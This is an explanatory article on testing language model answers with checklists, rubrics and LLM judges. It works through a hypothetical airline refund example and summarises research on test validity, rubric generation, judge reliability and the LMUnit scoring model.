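# Testing language model outputs with generated checklists and unit tests

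## What does it mean to test a language model's answer?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People who build products on such models need to know whether a reply is good, and they can check it against a list of small, separate requirements, such as giving the right sum or naming the deadline. Some of these checks run as code, and others are yes-or-no questions in ordinary language that a person or a second language model answers. Increasingly, language models also write the checks. The method takes its form and much of its vocabulary from software engineering.

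### Unit tests and the oracle problem

A software unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the programmer expects. For example, one test in the documentation of *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, passes the word "foo" to a function that turns letters into capitals. The test succeeds if the function returns "FOO".

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that recognises leap years. Given the year 1900, the function returns "false". To confirm that this is correct, the oracle needs the rule that a year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400. That rule is short and public, but for most programs nobody has worked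 out the correct outputs in advance, and doing so by hand takes a lot of work. This difficulty is called the oracle problem.

Software engineers have long faced the problem of deciding whether a program's output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle", meaning a way of making that decision, to William Howden's work in 1978. They judge that automating oracles has received far less research attention than generating inputs. Engineers can partly address the problem by asserting a condition that every output must meet, comparing two related runs of the same program, or running two programs that ought to agree. None of these methods needs a full account of correct behaviour, but each misses some errors. For example, a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year satisfies the assertion "any leap year it reports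 divides by 4" but wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year.

When no remedy works, Barr and colleagues leave the decision to a person, who draws on informal expectations and knowledge of the field. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that a program has one true oracle, because engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct.

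### Answers with no single right form

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. If ten experienced support agents answered the same customer, they would write ten different replies, and all ten might be good. A word-for-word comparison with any one of them would reject the other nine. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a model trained to score plain-language tests, gives this as the reason comparison with a reference answer fails on open-ended tasks. A test can also reject a good answer when the task has a definite end state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a flight-booking problem from a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution served the user better.

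An evaluator can also grade a response as a whole, without comparing it to an expected answer. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts grade responses this way on a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 meant that the response was relevant to the request but lacked critical details or included inaccuracies. A reply that leaves out a fee could therefore earn the same 3 as one that leads a customer to expect a refund they will not get. A developer who sees only the grade does not know whether to add missing information or correct an error.

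Qin and colleagues therefore split each instruction into yes/no questions. One instruction, which asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary, becomes eight questions. One of these is whether each review is just one sentence long, and the answer is "no" if even a single review runs to two. The smaller questions can still be as vague as a grade, though. Another item in the same benchmark asks whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues concede that people have trouble agreeing on what that means.

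### One refund and its tests

In a hypothetical case, an airline refunds tickets in full if the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking, and charges a fee of 50 euros per ticket after that. A customer cancels two 120-euro tickets 30 hours after booking, and a language model drafts the reply. The tickets cost 240 euros and the fees come to 100, so the correct refund is 140 euros.

A *test* is one check on one answer that ends in a pass, a fail or a score. An *executable test* runs as code and gives the same result each time on the same answer. Here, it reads the refund amount from the draft and compares it with 140. A *natural-language test* is a single criterion in words, such as "Does the reply explain the fee of 50 euros per ticket?", which a model or a person applies. A *judge* is a language model that decides whether an answer passes a test, or which of two answers is better. The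 *test author* is the model or person that writes the tests, and the same model can be both test author and judge.

Anthropic's guide describes coded checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Code that only searches the draft for "140" would fail a reply containing "one hundred and forty euros" and pass one containing "We cannot refund 140 euros." A judge can handle both wordings, but it may give different verdicts on different runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders.

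A *checklist* is a set of natural-language tests for one answer or one kind of answer. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for generating and scoring checklists, defines it as a set of yes/no questions, and the pass rate as the share of questions answered "yes". Each question may also have a weight from 0 to 100, in which case the score is the total weight of the "yes" questions divided by the total weight of all questions. A checklist with weights is a *rubric*. Suppose the question about the amount has weight 80 and the question about the fee has weight 20. A draft that explains the fee but promises 190 euros passes only the fee question, so its pass rate is 0.5 and its weighted score is 0.2. The term "rubric" comes from educational measurement, and its usage varies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any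 structured set of explicit criteria, with or without weights.

Both refund questions are *prompt-specific tests* because they apply only to this request. "Is the reply polite?" would be a *global test*, which a developer can apply to every reply the system produces.

### When the tests are wrong

Suppose the test author writes only the two tests for the amount and the fee. A draft offers 140 euros, explains the charge of 50 euros per ticket, and wrongly states that free cancellation ends 12 hours after booking. It passes both tests because neither checks the deadline. A bad answer that passes is a *false acceptance*.

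The test author then adds a third test, which requires the reply to apologise. The customer didn't ask for an apology, and the airline's policy doesn't require one. A correct draft without an apology fails this test, which is a *false rejection*. Under all three tests, the draft with the wrong deadline can outscore the correct draft just by opening with "We are sorry".

Barr and colleagues formalize these two errors by comparing a real oracle with an imagined ground-truth oracle that is always right. The real oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, so it makes no false acceptances. It is complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts, so it makes no false rejections. They write that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. The refund example shows how reducing one error can increase the other. If a reply must pass every test, each new test can only shrink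 the set of accepted replies, and it may remove good ones along with bad ones.

The apology is an invented requirement because the test author can cite nothing to support it. Mughal and Bilal want the first question about any oracle supplied by a language model to be what supports its verdict. They argue that the label "judge" describes how a verdict was reached but not why anyone should trust it. They review 83 studies of such oracles for software, and just over half reach a verdict without a specification. The figure of 140 euros comes from a written policy, while the apology comes from the test author's idea of good manners, at least until the airline adopts it. Similarly, Anthropic's illustrative tests for a refund conversation include the assertion that the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration. A company may well want that, but the company should be the one to decide.

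A test is *reliable* if it gives the same verdict when repeated, and *valid* if it measures what it was meant to measure. An executable test can be reliable without being valid. If the test author overlooks the words "per ticket" and deducts only one fee, the expected answer in the code will be 190 euros, and the test will reject every correct reply each time it runs. Afoud and Wu (2026) write in *VReAct*, a design for checking the work of AI agents, that determinism "buys repeatability, not correctness". One part of validity is content validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper that applies validity to language model benchmarks, defines as whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing it measures. The tests that ignored the deadline fell short on content validity.

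Judges can also be steady without being accurate, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge notices errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a merely steady judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. In the study, seven judges assessed scientific claims before and after edits. Some edits changed only the style. Others made a claim overreach its evidence, for instance by widening the population it covered, and human annotators had confirmed that these edits called for a different verdict. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered. This result concerns one demanding kind of judgement, and a refund amount is easier to check than the strength of a scientific claim.

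### Three uses of a test result

How good a test has to be depends on what someone does with the result. To rank two models, a developer runs both on many requests and compares their average scores. Faulty tests may do little harm here if they affect both models about equally. For example, a test that needlessly requires an apology lowers both averages and can leave the order intact.

When a developer is diagnosing one answer, the total hardly matters. Each verdict has to be right, because the developer wants to know, for example, that the amount is wrong and the explanation is fine.

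The most demanding use of tests is deciding whether to release an answer. A *release gate* is a rule that uses test results to release, redraft, withhold or escalate an answer before anyone receives it. The gate might send a draft with 190 euros back to the model and, after a second failure, pass the case to an employee. That last step is an *abstention*, which means that the system releases no answer or hands the case to a person. Afoud and Wu use "gate" more narrowly, for the coded check itself, and insist that the model that wrote the answer must not be able to overrule the verdict. Good average results are little reassurance here, because each false acceptance sends a bad answer to a particular customer and each false rejection delays a good one.

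A judge that ranks answers well may still be unsuitable for deciding which ones pass. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the true totals, which is good enough for many rankings. But almost all its errors were in the answers' favor. It credited answers with 10.4 percent of the items they lacked and overlooked 0.1 percent of the items they contained. Zhu concludes that a pass threshold based on such scores lets through more answers than it should, and that a team can discover this only by comparing the judge's verdicts with ones known to be correct.

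### From CheckList to model-written tests

Unit tests for language software go back to CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) because a single accuracy figure hides where a model fails. Its users write simple cases with known answers, edits that should leave the output unchanged, and edits that should change it in a known direction. Three commercial programs that classify text as favourable or unfavourable failed at least 90 percent of the cases built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a two-hour study with 18 practitioners, those with CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests on average and found 6.2 bugs worth investigating, while those who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 such bugs. CheckList tested a program's behaviour over many inputs, and the expected results were easy to state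 because the programs mostly returned labels. Checklists for a single piece of free text came later, and at first people wrote many of them. InFoBench has 2,250 questions for 500 instructions; for the 248 harder instructions, one expert wrote the instruction and its questions and a second expert validated them. Models then took over more of the writing. For *XIFBench* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following in several languages, GPT-4o extracted the yes/no requirements and two people checked those for a tenth of the instructions. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes several methods that automate the work further, including TICK, which generates a checklist from the instruction, and CheckEval, which breaks broad criteria into specific questions. By 2026 Zhou and Tan's library offered ten ready-made procedures of this kind.

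## How does a model write a checklist for an answer?

A developer gives a language model the request, sometimes with other material, and instructions on what makes a good test. The model drafts a checklist, then people or another model remove or fix the bad items.

The simplest method uses only the request. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) used it to build *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark of 842 requests that measures how well judges notice whether an answer follows instructions. They gave a model the user's latest message, the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and asked it to extract every constraint on the next answer.

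A model needs more than the user's latest message to write a checklist, because instructions can conflict. In one case from the benchmark, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points and the user asks for five. The checklist requires three, because system prompts take priority in the benchmark. A model that saw only the user's message would have written a test for five bullet points, which would reject the correct answer.

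### Rules for writing items

Prompts that ask a model to write a checklist tend to contain the same few rules. The first is to put one requirement in each item. In *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, the judge must answer "no" if any part of an item is unmet. A reply that gives the right refund but omits the fee would therefore fail "Does the reply give the amount and explain the fee?", just as a reply that gets both wrong would. But splitting can go too far, so Wen and colleagues tell the model to merge constraints that depend on each other, so that a judge can understand each item without reading the rest.

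Each item also needs a yes-or-no answer that a judge can find by looking at the reply. Li and colleagues ban words such as "good" and "almost" because judges may interpret them differently. They also ask for items to include details from the particular case. For example, a judge has to work out the correct refund to answer "Is the refund correct?" but can answer "Is the refund 140 euros?" just by reading the reply.

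Duplicates are a problem because a repeated requirement counts twice in the score.

The hardest rule to apply is that the test author must not add requirements the request does not imply. Wen and colleagues forbid invented constraints and tell the model to ignore background texts and examples. If a customer pastes in an old email from the airline, the model should not treat that email as instructions for the reply. But what a request implies is often a matter of judgement. In one example from RubricHub, a patient asks why a foot turns red after ankle surgery. The rubric gives 10 points for listing warning signs that need urgent care and 5 points for suggesting self-care such as raising the leg, though the patient asked for neither. Most doctors would probably insist on the warning signs, but an answer without the self-care advice could still be good.

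### A checklist for the refund

A test author might draft this item for the airline's reply: "Does the reply explain the refund policy clearly and correctly?" The word "clearly" is vague, and a judge that lacks the policy cannot check whether the reply is correct. The item also covers both the fee and the deadline, so items 2 and 3 below replace it.

1. Does the reply state that the total refund is 140 euros?
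2. Does the reply state that the airline charges a fee of 50 euros for each ticket?
3. If the reply gives a deadline for free cancellation, is that deadline 24 hours after booking?
4. Does the reply confirm the cancellation of both tickets?
5. Does the reply offer only the refund, without a voucher or other compensation?

Item 3 starts with "if" because a good reply doesn't have to mention the deadline. The draft that put the deadline at 12 hours passed the tests for the amount and the fee but fails this item. Item 5 checks for any promise that the airline never authorised. No item requires an apology.

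Only item 4 of the five follows from the customer's message. The others depend on the airline's policy, so a test author without the policy would have to leave them out or guess.

### Where the criteria come from

When a model has only the request, its criteria tend to be generic. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) measured this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. According to the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the set's 48,562 criteria. Dhole had the open model Qwen3-14B write criteria from the conversation alone and compared them with the physicians' criteria. On average, 56 percent of the criteria in each list had no sufficiently similar counterpart in the other. Dhole calls the model's unmatched criteria "hallucinations", although a criterion can be sound even if no physician wrote it. The rates also depend heavily on how similar two criteria must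 be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, the share of "hallucinations" drops to 9 percent, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than as error rates.

One of the conversations comes from someone in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' criteria include advice to raise the hips and not push the cord back if the umbilical cord comes out first. The model's ten criteria are more general, such as recommending a transfer if complications arise. Negative points are meant for harmful behaviour, but the model assigned them to good behaviour in all five of its negative criteria. For example, it gave minus 5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Taken literally, a reply that does everything right gains 17 points, loses 17 and scores zero.

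Dhole's remedy is to search for similar questions that already have criteria written by physicians, and to show the test author 20 of these questions with their criteria. The share of physicians' criteria without a counterpart among the generated criteria fell from 56 to 41 percent, and "hallucinations" fell from 56 to 42 percent. The rank correlation between scores based on the generated criteria and scores based on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.43 to 0.55.

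In the labour example, the new list is more practical and covers preparations for transport, but it still omits the umbilical cord. Criteria for other patients can show the model what physicians care about but lack the detail that this patient needs. They can also bring in requirements from another case. For example, an airline that retrieved old refund checklists might include the fee for a different kind of ticket. The share of overly similar pairs of criteria also rose, from 13 to 17 percent. In the labour example, one criterion rewards urging a transfer and another penalises failing to urge it, so a reply that omits this advice is marked down twice.

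A sample answer gives the test author a concrete picture of a full reply. Li and colleagues include one because they found that criteria written from the question alone drift away from what answers contain. But they also prompt for criteria that enforce "clarifications, safety notes, or formatting patterns absent from the [Question]", which turns features of one answer into requirements for all of them. If the sample refund reply opens with an apology, the rubric may require one, and if the sample wrongly promises 190 euros, the rubric may reject every correct reply. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which concerns questions about images, reduces this risk by showing the test author only answers from datasets with trustworthy human annotations. Where the annotations are noisy or missing, the test author works without a sample answer.

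Preference data consist of answers to the same request with a record of which one people preferred. In *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026), a model writes criteria that explain the preference. A judge applies these criteria to the answers, and they are kept only if the judge picks the answer that people preferred. This can uncover expectations that nobody states in a request, for instance that customers want to see the amount in the first sentence. It can also produce criteria based on accidental differences between the answers. If the preferred reply happened to be longer, the criterion "The reply has more than 150 words" would explain the choice. CDRRM would keep this criterion because it checks the criteria on the same two answers used to write them.

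Criteria written by comparing two answers have to apply later to a single answer. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) therefore requires each criterion to be checkable without the other answer. An airline with only one draft could not use the criterion "more detailed than the other reply."

RubricHub has several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write a rubric of 3 to 25 weighted criteria from the question and a sample answer. Another prompt then merges the rubrics, combining criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. For example, "Verify code compiles" and "Verify code compiles without warnings" stay separate. If combined criteria have different weights, the resulting criterion gets the higher one. Merging can fill gaps in one model's rubric with criteria from another, but it can also collect mistakes from each model, because a criterion stays in the rubric even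 if only one model wrote it.

The last step makes the rubric harder. Li and colleagues found that strong answers often pass all the basic criteria, so the rubric can't distinguish between them. They show a model two high-scoring answers and ask for stricter criteria that the better one passes and the other fails. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a particular edge case efficiently. However, this risks turning any difference between two good answers into a requirement. If only one of two correct refund replies mentions how long the bank transfer takes, the other could fail the stricter rubric.

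To test the steps, Li and colleagues trained a model on rubrics from increasingly complete versions of the pipeline. Its HealthBench score rose from 60.9 with rubrics from a single plain prompt to 63.8 when they added the sample answer and writing rules, 65.0 when they added merging, and 66.2 when they added sharpening. Each step made the rubrics more useful for training, though useful rubrics can still contain wrong criteria.

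### Checking the draft

For *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed checklists for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps. An agent receives instructions from the user, the system prompt, project files and tool descriptions. It receives some of these only after it takes a certain action, so a test author cannot find every instruction by reading the request.

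Ding and colleagues ran a reference agent, based on GPT-5.1, 16 times on each of 217 tasks and recorded what it received and did. GPT-5.1 then proposed yes/no checks from each record and merged them into one checklist per task. Every check had to begin with "Check whether the assistant" and avoid references to the particular run. Otherwise, a check might describe what the reference agent happened to do instead of what its instructions required. This process produced 7,098 checks, about 33 per task.

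People and a language model reviewed the merged checklists together, and people spot-checked 20 percent of them. Two annotators also independently audited a sample of checks to see whether each one had a clear yes-or-no answer, was supported by the agent's instructions, and did not conflict with or duplicate another. More than 95 percent met all these conditions. Some faulty checks combined several requirements, while others relied on constraints that no instruction stated or did not make clear when they applied. Faults were most common in checks based on tool descriptions and on documents that explain special skills, which leave much implicit. Checks based on system prompts were among the most reliable.

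This is a good result for individual checks, but at 33 checks per task, a fault rate just under 5 percent would still leave one or two doubtful checks in an average checklist. The audit also covered only checks on the lists, so it could not show how many requirements were missing.

Wen and colleagues did have people look for omissions. Their annotators compared every checklist with the full conversation and corrected any errors. The guidelines name four other faults:

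- vague items, such as "your response must be correct"
- constraints from earlier in the conversation that no longer apply
- invented constraints
- wrong paraphrases, such as "unordered list" for "ordered list"

A corrected item had to come from the material provided and make sense on its own. Wen and colleagues describe how to correct draft checklists but do not report how many needed correction, so readers cannot tell from their paper how good the drafts were.

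*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports how developers revised 50 model-written rubrics for judging bug fixes. They removed unnecessary requirements from 31 rubrics and corrected factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug, in 9. No rubric needed a complete rewrite. The edits were mostly small, with a median equivalent to 14 percent of the draft, but a small edit can matter a lot if it prevents the rejection of a correct fix.

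Expert time is expensive, and teams limit their use of it in different ways. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted on each criterion, and a criterion needed at least two votes to stay. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model first flagged items that looked ambiguous or combined several claims. An expert then decided whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each one. The review usually took two or three rounds, even though experts had written the original items.

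Having a model review a checklist without human help is cheaper, but it can make the checklist worse. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested a generated checklist of 10 checks for detecting hallucinations. It passed 42.9 percent of faithful answers at first, but only 35.7 percent after a model reviewed it and expanded it to 15 checks. When the revision used examples that people had labelled, the checklist passed 71.4 percent of faithful answers and still caught 89.3 percent of unfaithful ones. The labels showed the model which small inaccuracies people would accept. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

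### One checklist for every request, or a new one each time?

Global tests are much easier to review carefully, because experts need to correct them only once. In a live system, nobody may have time to read a new prompt-specific checklist before the reply goes out. Zhou and Tan's library supports both approaches. Some of its generators work from a single input, and others derive a shared checklist from a larger body of material.

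*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) argues for a shared set of criteria, because the criteria that separate better answers from worse ones come from a small, recurring vocabulary, including factuality, completeness and safety. That may be true of the criteria's names, but a judge can use "Is the reply factually correct?" to check the refund only if it can work out the 140 euros for itself.

Dhole compared broad and question-specific criteria, all written by humans. Judges had to score a physician's reply above a bad one using 5 general criteria, 37 criteria shared among groups of questions, or criteria written for the specific question. The question-specific criteria worked best. With broader criteria, both replies often passed and tied. The comparison favours specific criteria, however, because a model wrote the bad replies to satisfy criteria for other, randomly chosen questions, so many of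 them probably didn't address the question. Replies that address the right question but contain one serious error would have been a harder test.

The two kinds can also work together. In *APTER* (2026), experts set the general criteria, and models turn the relevant ones into specific criteria for each request. Other models merge the proposals, check them for clarity and repetition, and adjust the wording and weights. Each specific criterion keeps the identifier of the expert criterion it came from. For example, an airline could approve "The reply states every charge" once, and a model could fill in "50 euros per ticket" for a particular customer. The model could require an apology only if the airline had approved a criterion that called for one.

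## How is an answer scored against a checklist?

The simplest method is to give a judge the request, the answer and one checklist item, ask whether the answer meets that item, and repeat this in a new call for each remaining item. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that does this by default. The software makes five separate calls to a model for the five items on the refund checklist. Each call returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with one or two sentences of explanation that cite the answer.

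The score depends heavily on the instructions that accompany the item. Autorubric's prompt tells the judge to be strict about facts and flexible about wording. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge writes a critique before its verdict. The answer must meet every part of an item, as in RubricHub, but it doesn't need to include every example. If an item lists warning signs after "such as", the answer can leave some out.

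Items with negative points are easy to misread, because "met" means that the answer contains the fault. If a rubric deducts points for "The reply promises a voucher", a good reply should be marked "unmet". A judge that takes "met" to mean "good" would mark every good reply "met" and wrongly deduct points.

### One call per item or one for the whole checklist

A judge can also read the whole checklist at once and return a verdict for each item. This takes fewer calls, but the verdict on one item may depend on the other items. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. An ideal judge would return the same verdict on an item whatever the other items were.

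One likely source of interference is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 judges of essays for this effect. After an adjustment for the essays' overall quality, scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. A criterion's position in the prompt can also affect its score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores at once and found a significant effect of position in 58 of 60 tests.

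*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, found judges less accurate when they worked through a whole checklist in one pass, probably because they could miss some requirements when checking many together. But Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found little difference with newer judges. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge nine sets of human-labelled answers, once item by item and once with the whole rubric. Only two of the 27 comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy after correction for the number of tests. Both favoured the whole rubric, and both concerned essays by language learners, which the judges rated on a scale with several levels. On the two sets with yes/no items, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points.

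Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different verdict on 24 percent of items when given the whole rubric. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since repeating a sample of the whole-rubric requests changed 14 percent of its verdicts. The rest may come from interference or from a model update in the eight days between the runs. A developer comparing average scores can ignore these changes if they cancel out, but they could include the verdict on a particular customer's refund.

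Separate calls cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls in this experiment, which had about five items per answer. Very long rubrics can also exceed what a judge can read at once. *RubriX* (2026) reports that a small judge with a limit of 32,000 tokens (word pieces) could fit at most 20 descriptions of 1,500 tokens each.

### Items that do not apply

The third refund item is about whether the deadline for free cancellation is correct, if the reply gives one. If the reply gives no deadline, the item is not applicable. "Cannot assess" is for cases where the judge lacks what it needs for a verdict, for instance because an attachment is missing or the text is garbled. Under Autorubric's prompt, the judge should use this verdict rarely, and never for an item that the answer fails to meet. Autorubric has no "not applicable" verdict for yes/no items. A test author can avoid the problem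 by rewording the item as "The reply gives no wrong deadline for free cancellation", which a reply without a deadline passes.

The developer must also decide how such verdicts affect the score. By default, Autorubric skips the item and calculates the score from the rest. It can also give the item partial credit, such as half, score it as zero, or count it as a failure. If a reply passes the other four refund items, skipping the third gives it 4 out of 4, while counting it as a failure gives it 4 out of 5.

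Skipping an item is reasonable when the reply has no deadline to check, but dangerous when the item concerns the refund amount. A reply with a garbled sentence about the refund could pass the other four items and get a perfect score, even though nobody can tell what it promises the customer. In a release gate, it would be safer to treat "cannot assess" as a failure or send the case to a person.

Judges also mark criteria "not applicable" when they do apply. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 model-written chatbot conversations in which one criterion, about how specific the advice was, did not apply to nine answers. Gemini 3 Flash marked it "not applicable" for 16 answers and was right about six of them. A scoring method that skips "not applicable" criteria would leave this criterion out of the other ten answers' scores, although it should have counted.

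### Repeated votes and panels of judges

A judge's verdict may change from one run to the next, so a developer can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, or take the majority across a panel of different models. Autorubric supports both methods. It can also weight the judges' votes, require every judge to vote "met", or count an item as met if at least one judge votes that way. For an ordinary item, requiring unanimity makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common, and accepting a single vote does the opposite.

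Taking a majority vote among judges reduces errors less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each err on 10 percent of verdicts, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 percent of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10 percent when their errors are identical.

In practice, the gains from majority voting have been small or absent. Rao and Callison-Burch tried majorities of three and five votes on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. Gemini 3 Flash, which matched 60.4 percent of the reference labels with one vote, improved by at most 1.1 points. GPT-5.4-nano got worse by 2 to 4 points. A panel of Gemini, GPT and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B matched 57.1 percent, less than Gemini alone, and cost more. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

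Rao and Callison-Burch's later comparison of 2026 judges points to the same conclusion. When they took the median verdict of several judges, the panel was never significantly more accurate than its best member. The judges tended to be wrong about the same answers. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. On criteria with several levels, the three language models repeated 96 percent of Jev's most confident errors. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about 50 percent.

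The choice of judge can matter more than the number of votes. For *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash assess reports by three AI research agents against 931 yes/no criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5 percent of verdicts, and in three quarters of the disagreements, Gemini marked a criterion as met when Claude did not. As a result, OpenAI's agent scored 0.62 with Claude as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini, so its average report would have met a pass mark of 0.7 only with Gemini. Nobody checked the disputed verdicts independently, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

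### LMUnit, a model trained to score tests

Most of the judges so far are general models that follow a prompt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Contextual AI, instead trained a model called LMUnit to score natural-language tests. They started from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. LMUnit takes a test, a request and an answer, and returns a score and, if the developer wants one, a written reason.

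The test can come with a reference answer and a description of what each score means. Adding these raised the correlation between the larger model's scores and human scores from 0.67 to 0.72 on the FLASK benchmark and from 0.61 to 0.68 on BiGGen Bench.

Ordinary training data record which answer people preferred or how they rated it, but often not which requirements it met. So Saad-Falcon and colleagues had models write tests for existing requests, then write answers that met each test to different degrees. For the test "Does the reply explain the fee of 50 euros per ticket?", one reply might state the full rule, another might mention a fee without the amount, and a third might leave the fee out. Training on these answers teaches the scoring model to judge how well an answer meets the requirement instead of how polished it is overall. Some training examples also included written reasoning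 followed by a score.

LMUnit's score is an expected value. The model assigns a probability to each whole-number score, multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. If it gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 2, 4 and 5, the result is

0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.9.

Taking the most likely score would give 4. It would also give 4 for a better answer with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, whose expected value is 4.2. The expected value can therefore rank answers that would otherwise tie. But it doesn't show how the probability is spread, since an expected value of 3 can come from probability concentrated on 3 or split evenly between 1 and 5. The developer still has to choose a cut-off to turn the expected value into a pass or a fail.

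Training reduces the sum of three losses, which are numbers that grow as the model's output gets worse:

- The token loss is −log P for each token of the example's reason and score, where P is the probability the model gave to that token. It depends only on the probability of the right score, so when the right score is 4, a model that favours 5 may do no better than one that favours 1.
- The squared error is (y − ŷ)², where y is the correct score and ŷ the expected value. If the correct score is 4, a prediction of 3.9 costs 0.01 and a prediction of 2 costs 4.
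- The preference loss is −log σ(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), where ŷ₁ is the score of the preferred answer, ŷ₂ the score of the other, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. For a tie, the loss is the squared difference between the scores.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The averages mix correlations with percentages of correct verdicts, so they are useful for comparing versions of LMUnit but hard to interpret on their own.

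| Part of the method | Benchmarks | Average without it | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error and preference loss, added to the token loss | 6 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Synthetic tests with score descriptions, added to existing ratings | 6 | 77.9 | 81.5 |
| Expected value instead of the most likely score | 6 | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| Written reasons in the training data | 3 | 76.9 | 77.1 |
| Written reasons at scoring time | 3 | 77.1 | 70.0 |

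The extra losses helped the small model more, raising its average from 74.6 to 77.4, though it did slightly better without the preference loss. Using the expected value as the score made the biggest difference on RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two answers. Accuracy rose from 70 to 92 percent, probably because whole-number scores often tie.

Training on a set of synthetic answers without score descriptions lowered the average by 2.8 points when the model learned from individual ratings, but raised it by 4.0 points when the model learned from pairs of the same kind of data. This may be because it is easier to write one answer that is better than another than to give each the right score.

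The average fell from 77.1 to 70.0 when the model wrote out its reasons before giving a score. Further training, which rewarded reasons that led to correct scores, raised it only to 71.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rated the reasons 4.4 out of 5 for how well they matched the score and the criteria, so a developer can't conclude from a convincing reason that the score is right.

In *RubricEval*, by contrast, judges were more reliable when they reasoned first, possibly because the two papers tested different kinds of judge. *RubricEval* used prompted judges, which may need to work through the evidence before scoring. LMUnit's advantage comes largely from its spread of probabilities, and writing a reason first may concentrate that probability on the score the reason supports, which would lose finer distinctions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

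### How newer judges compare

Even against the 2024 models used in these experiments, LMUnit was not always better. On InFoBench's yes/no questions, GPT-4o agreed with experts 92.8 percent of the time and the large LMUnit 89.0 percent. On Contextual AI's own tests for finance and engineering, LMUnit scored 93.6 percent and GPT-4o 81.8 percent.

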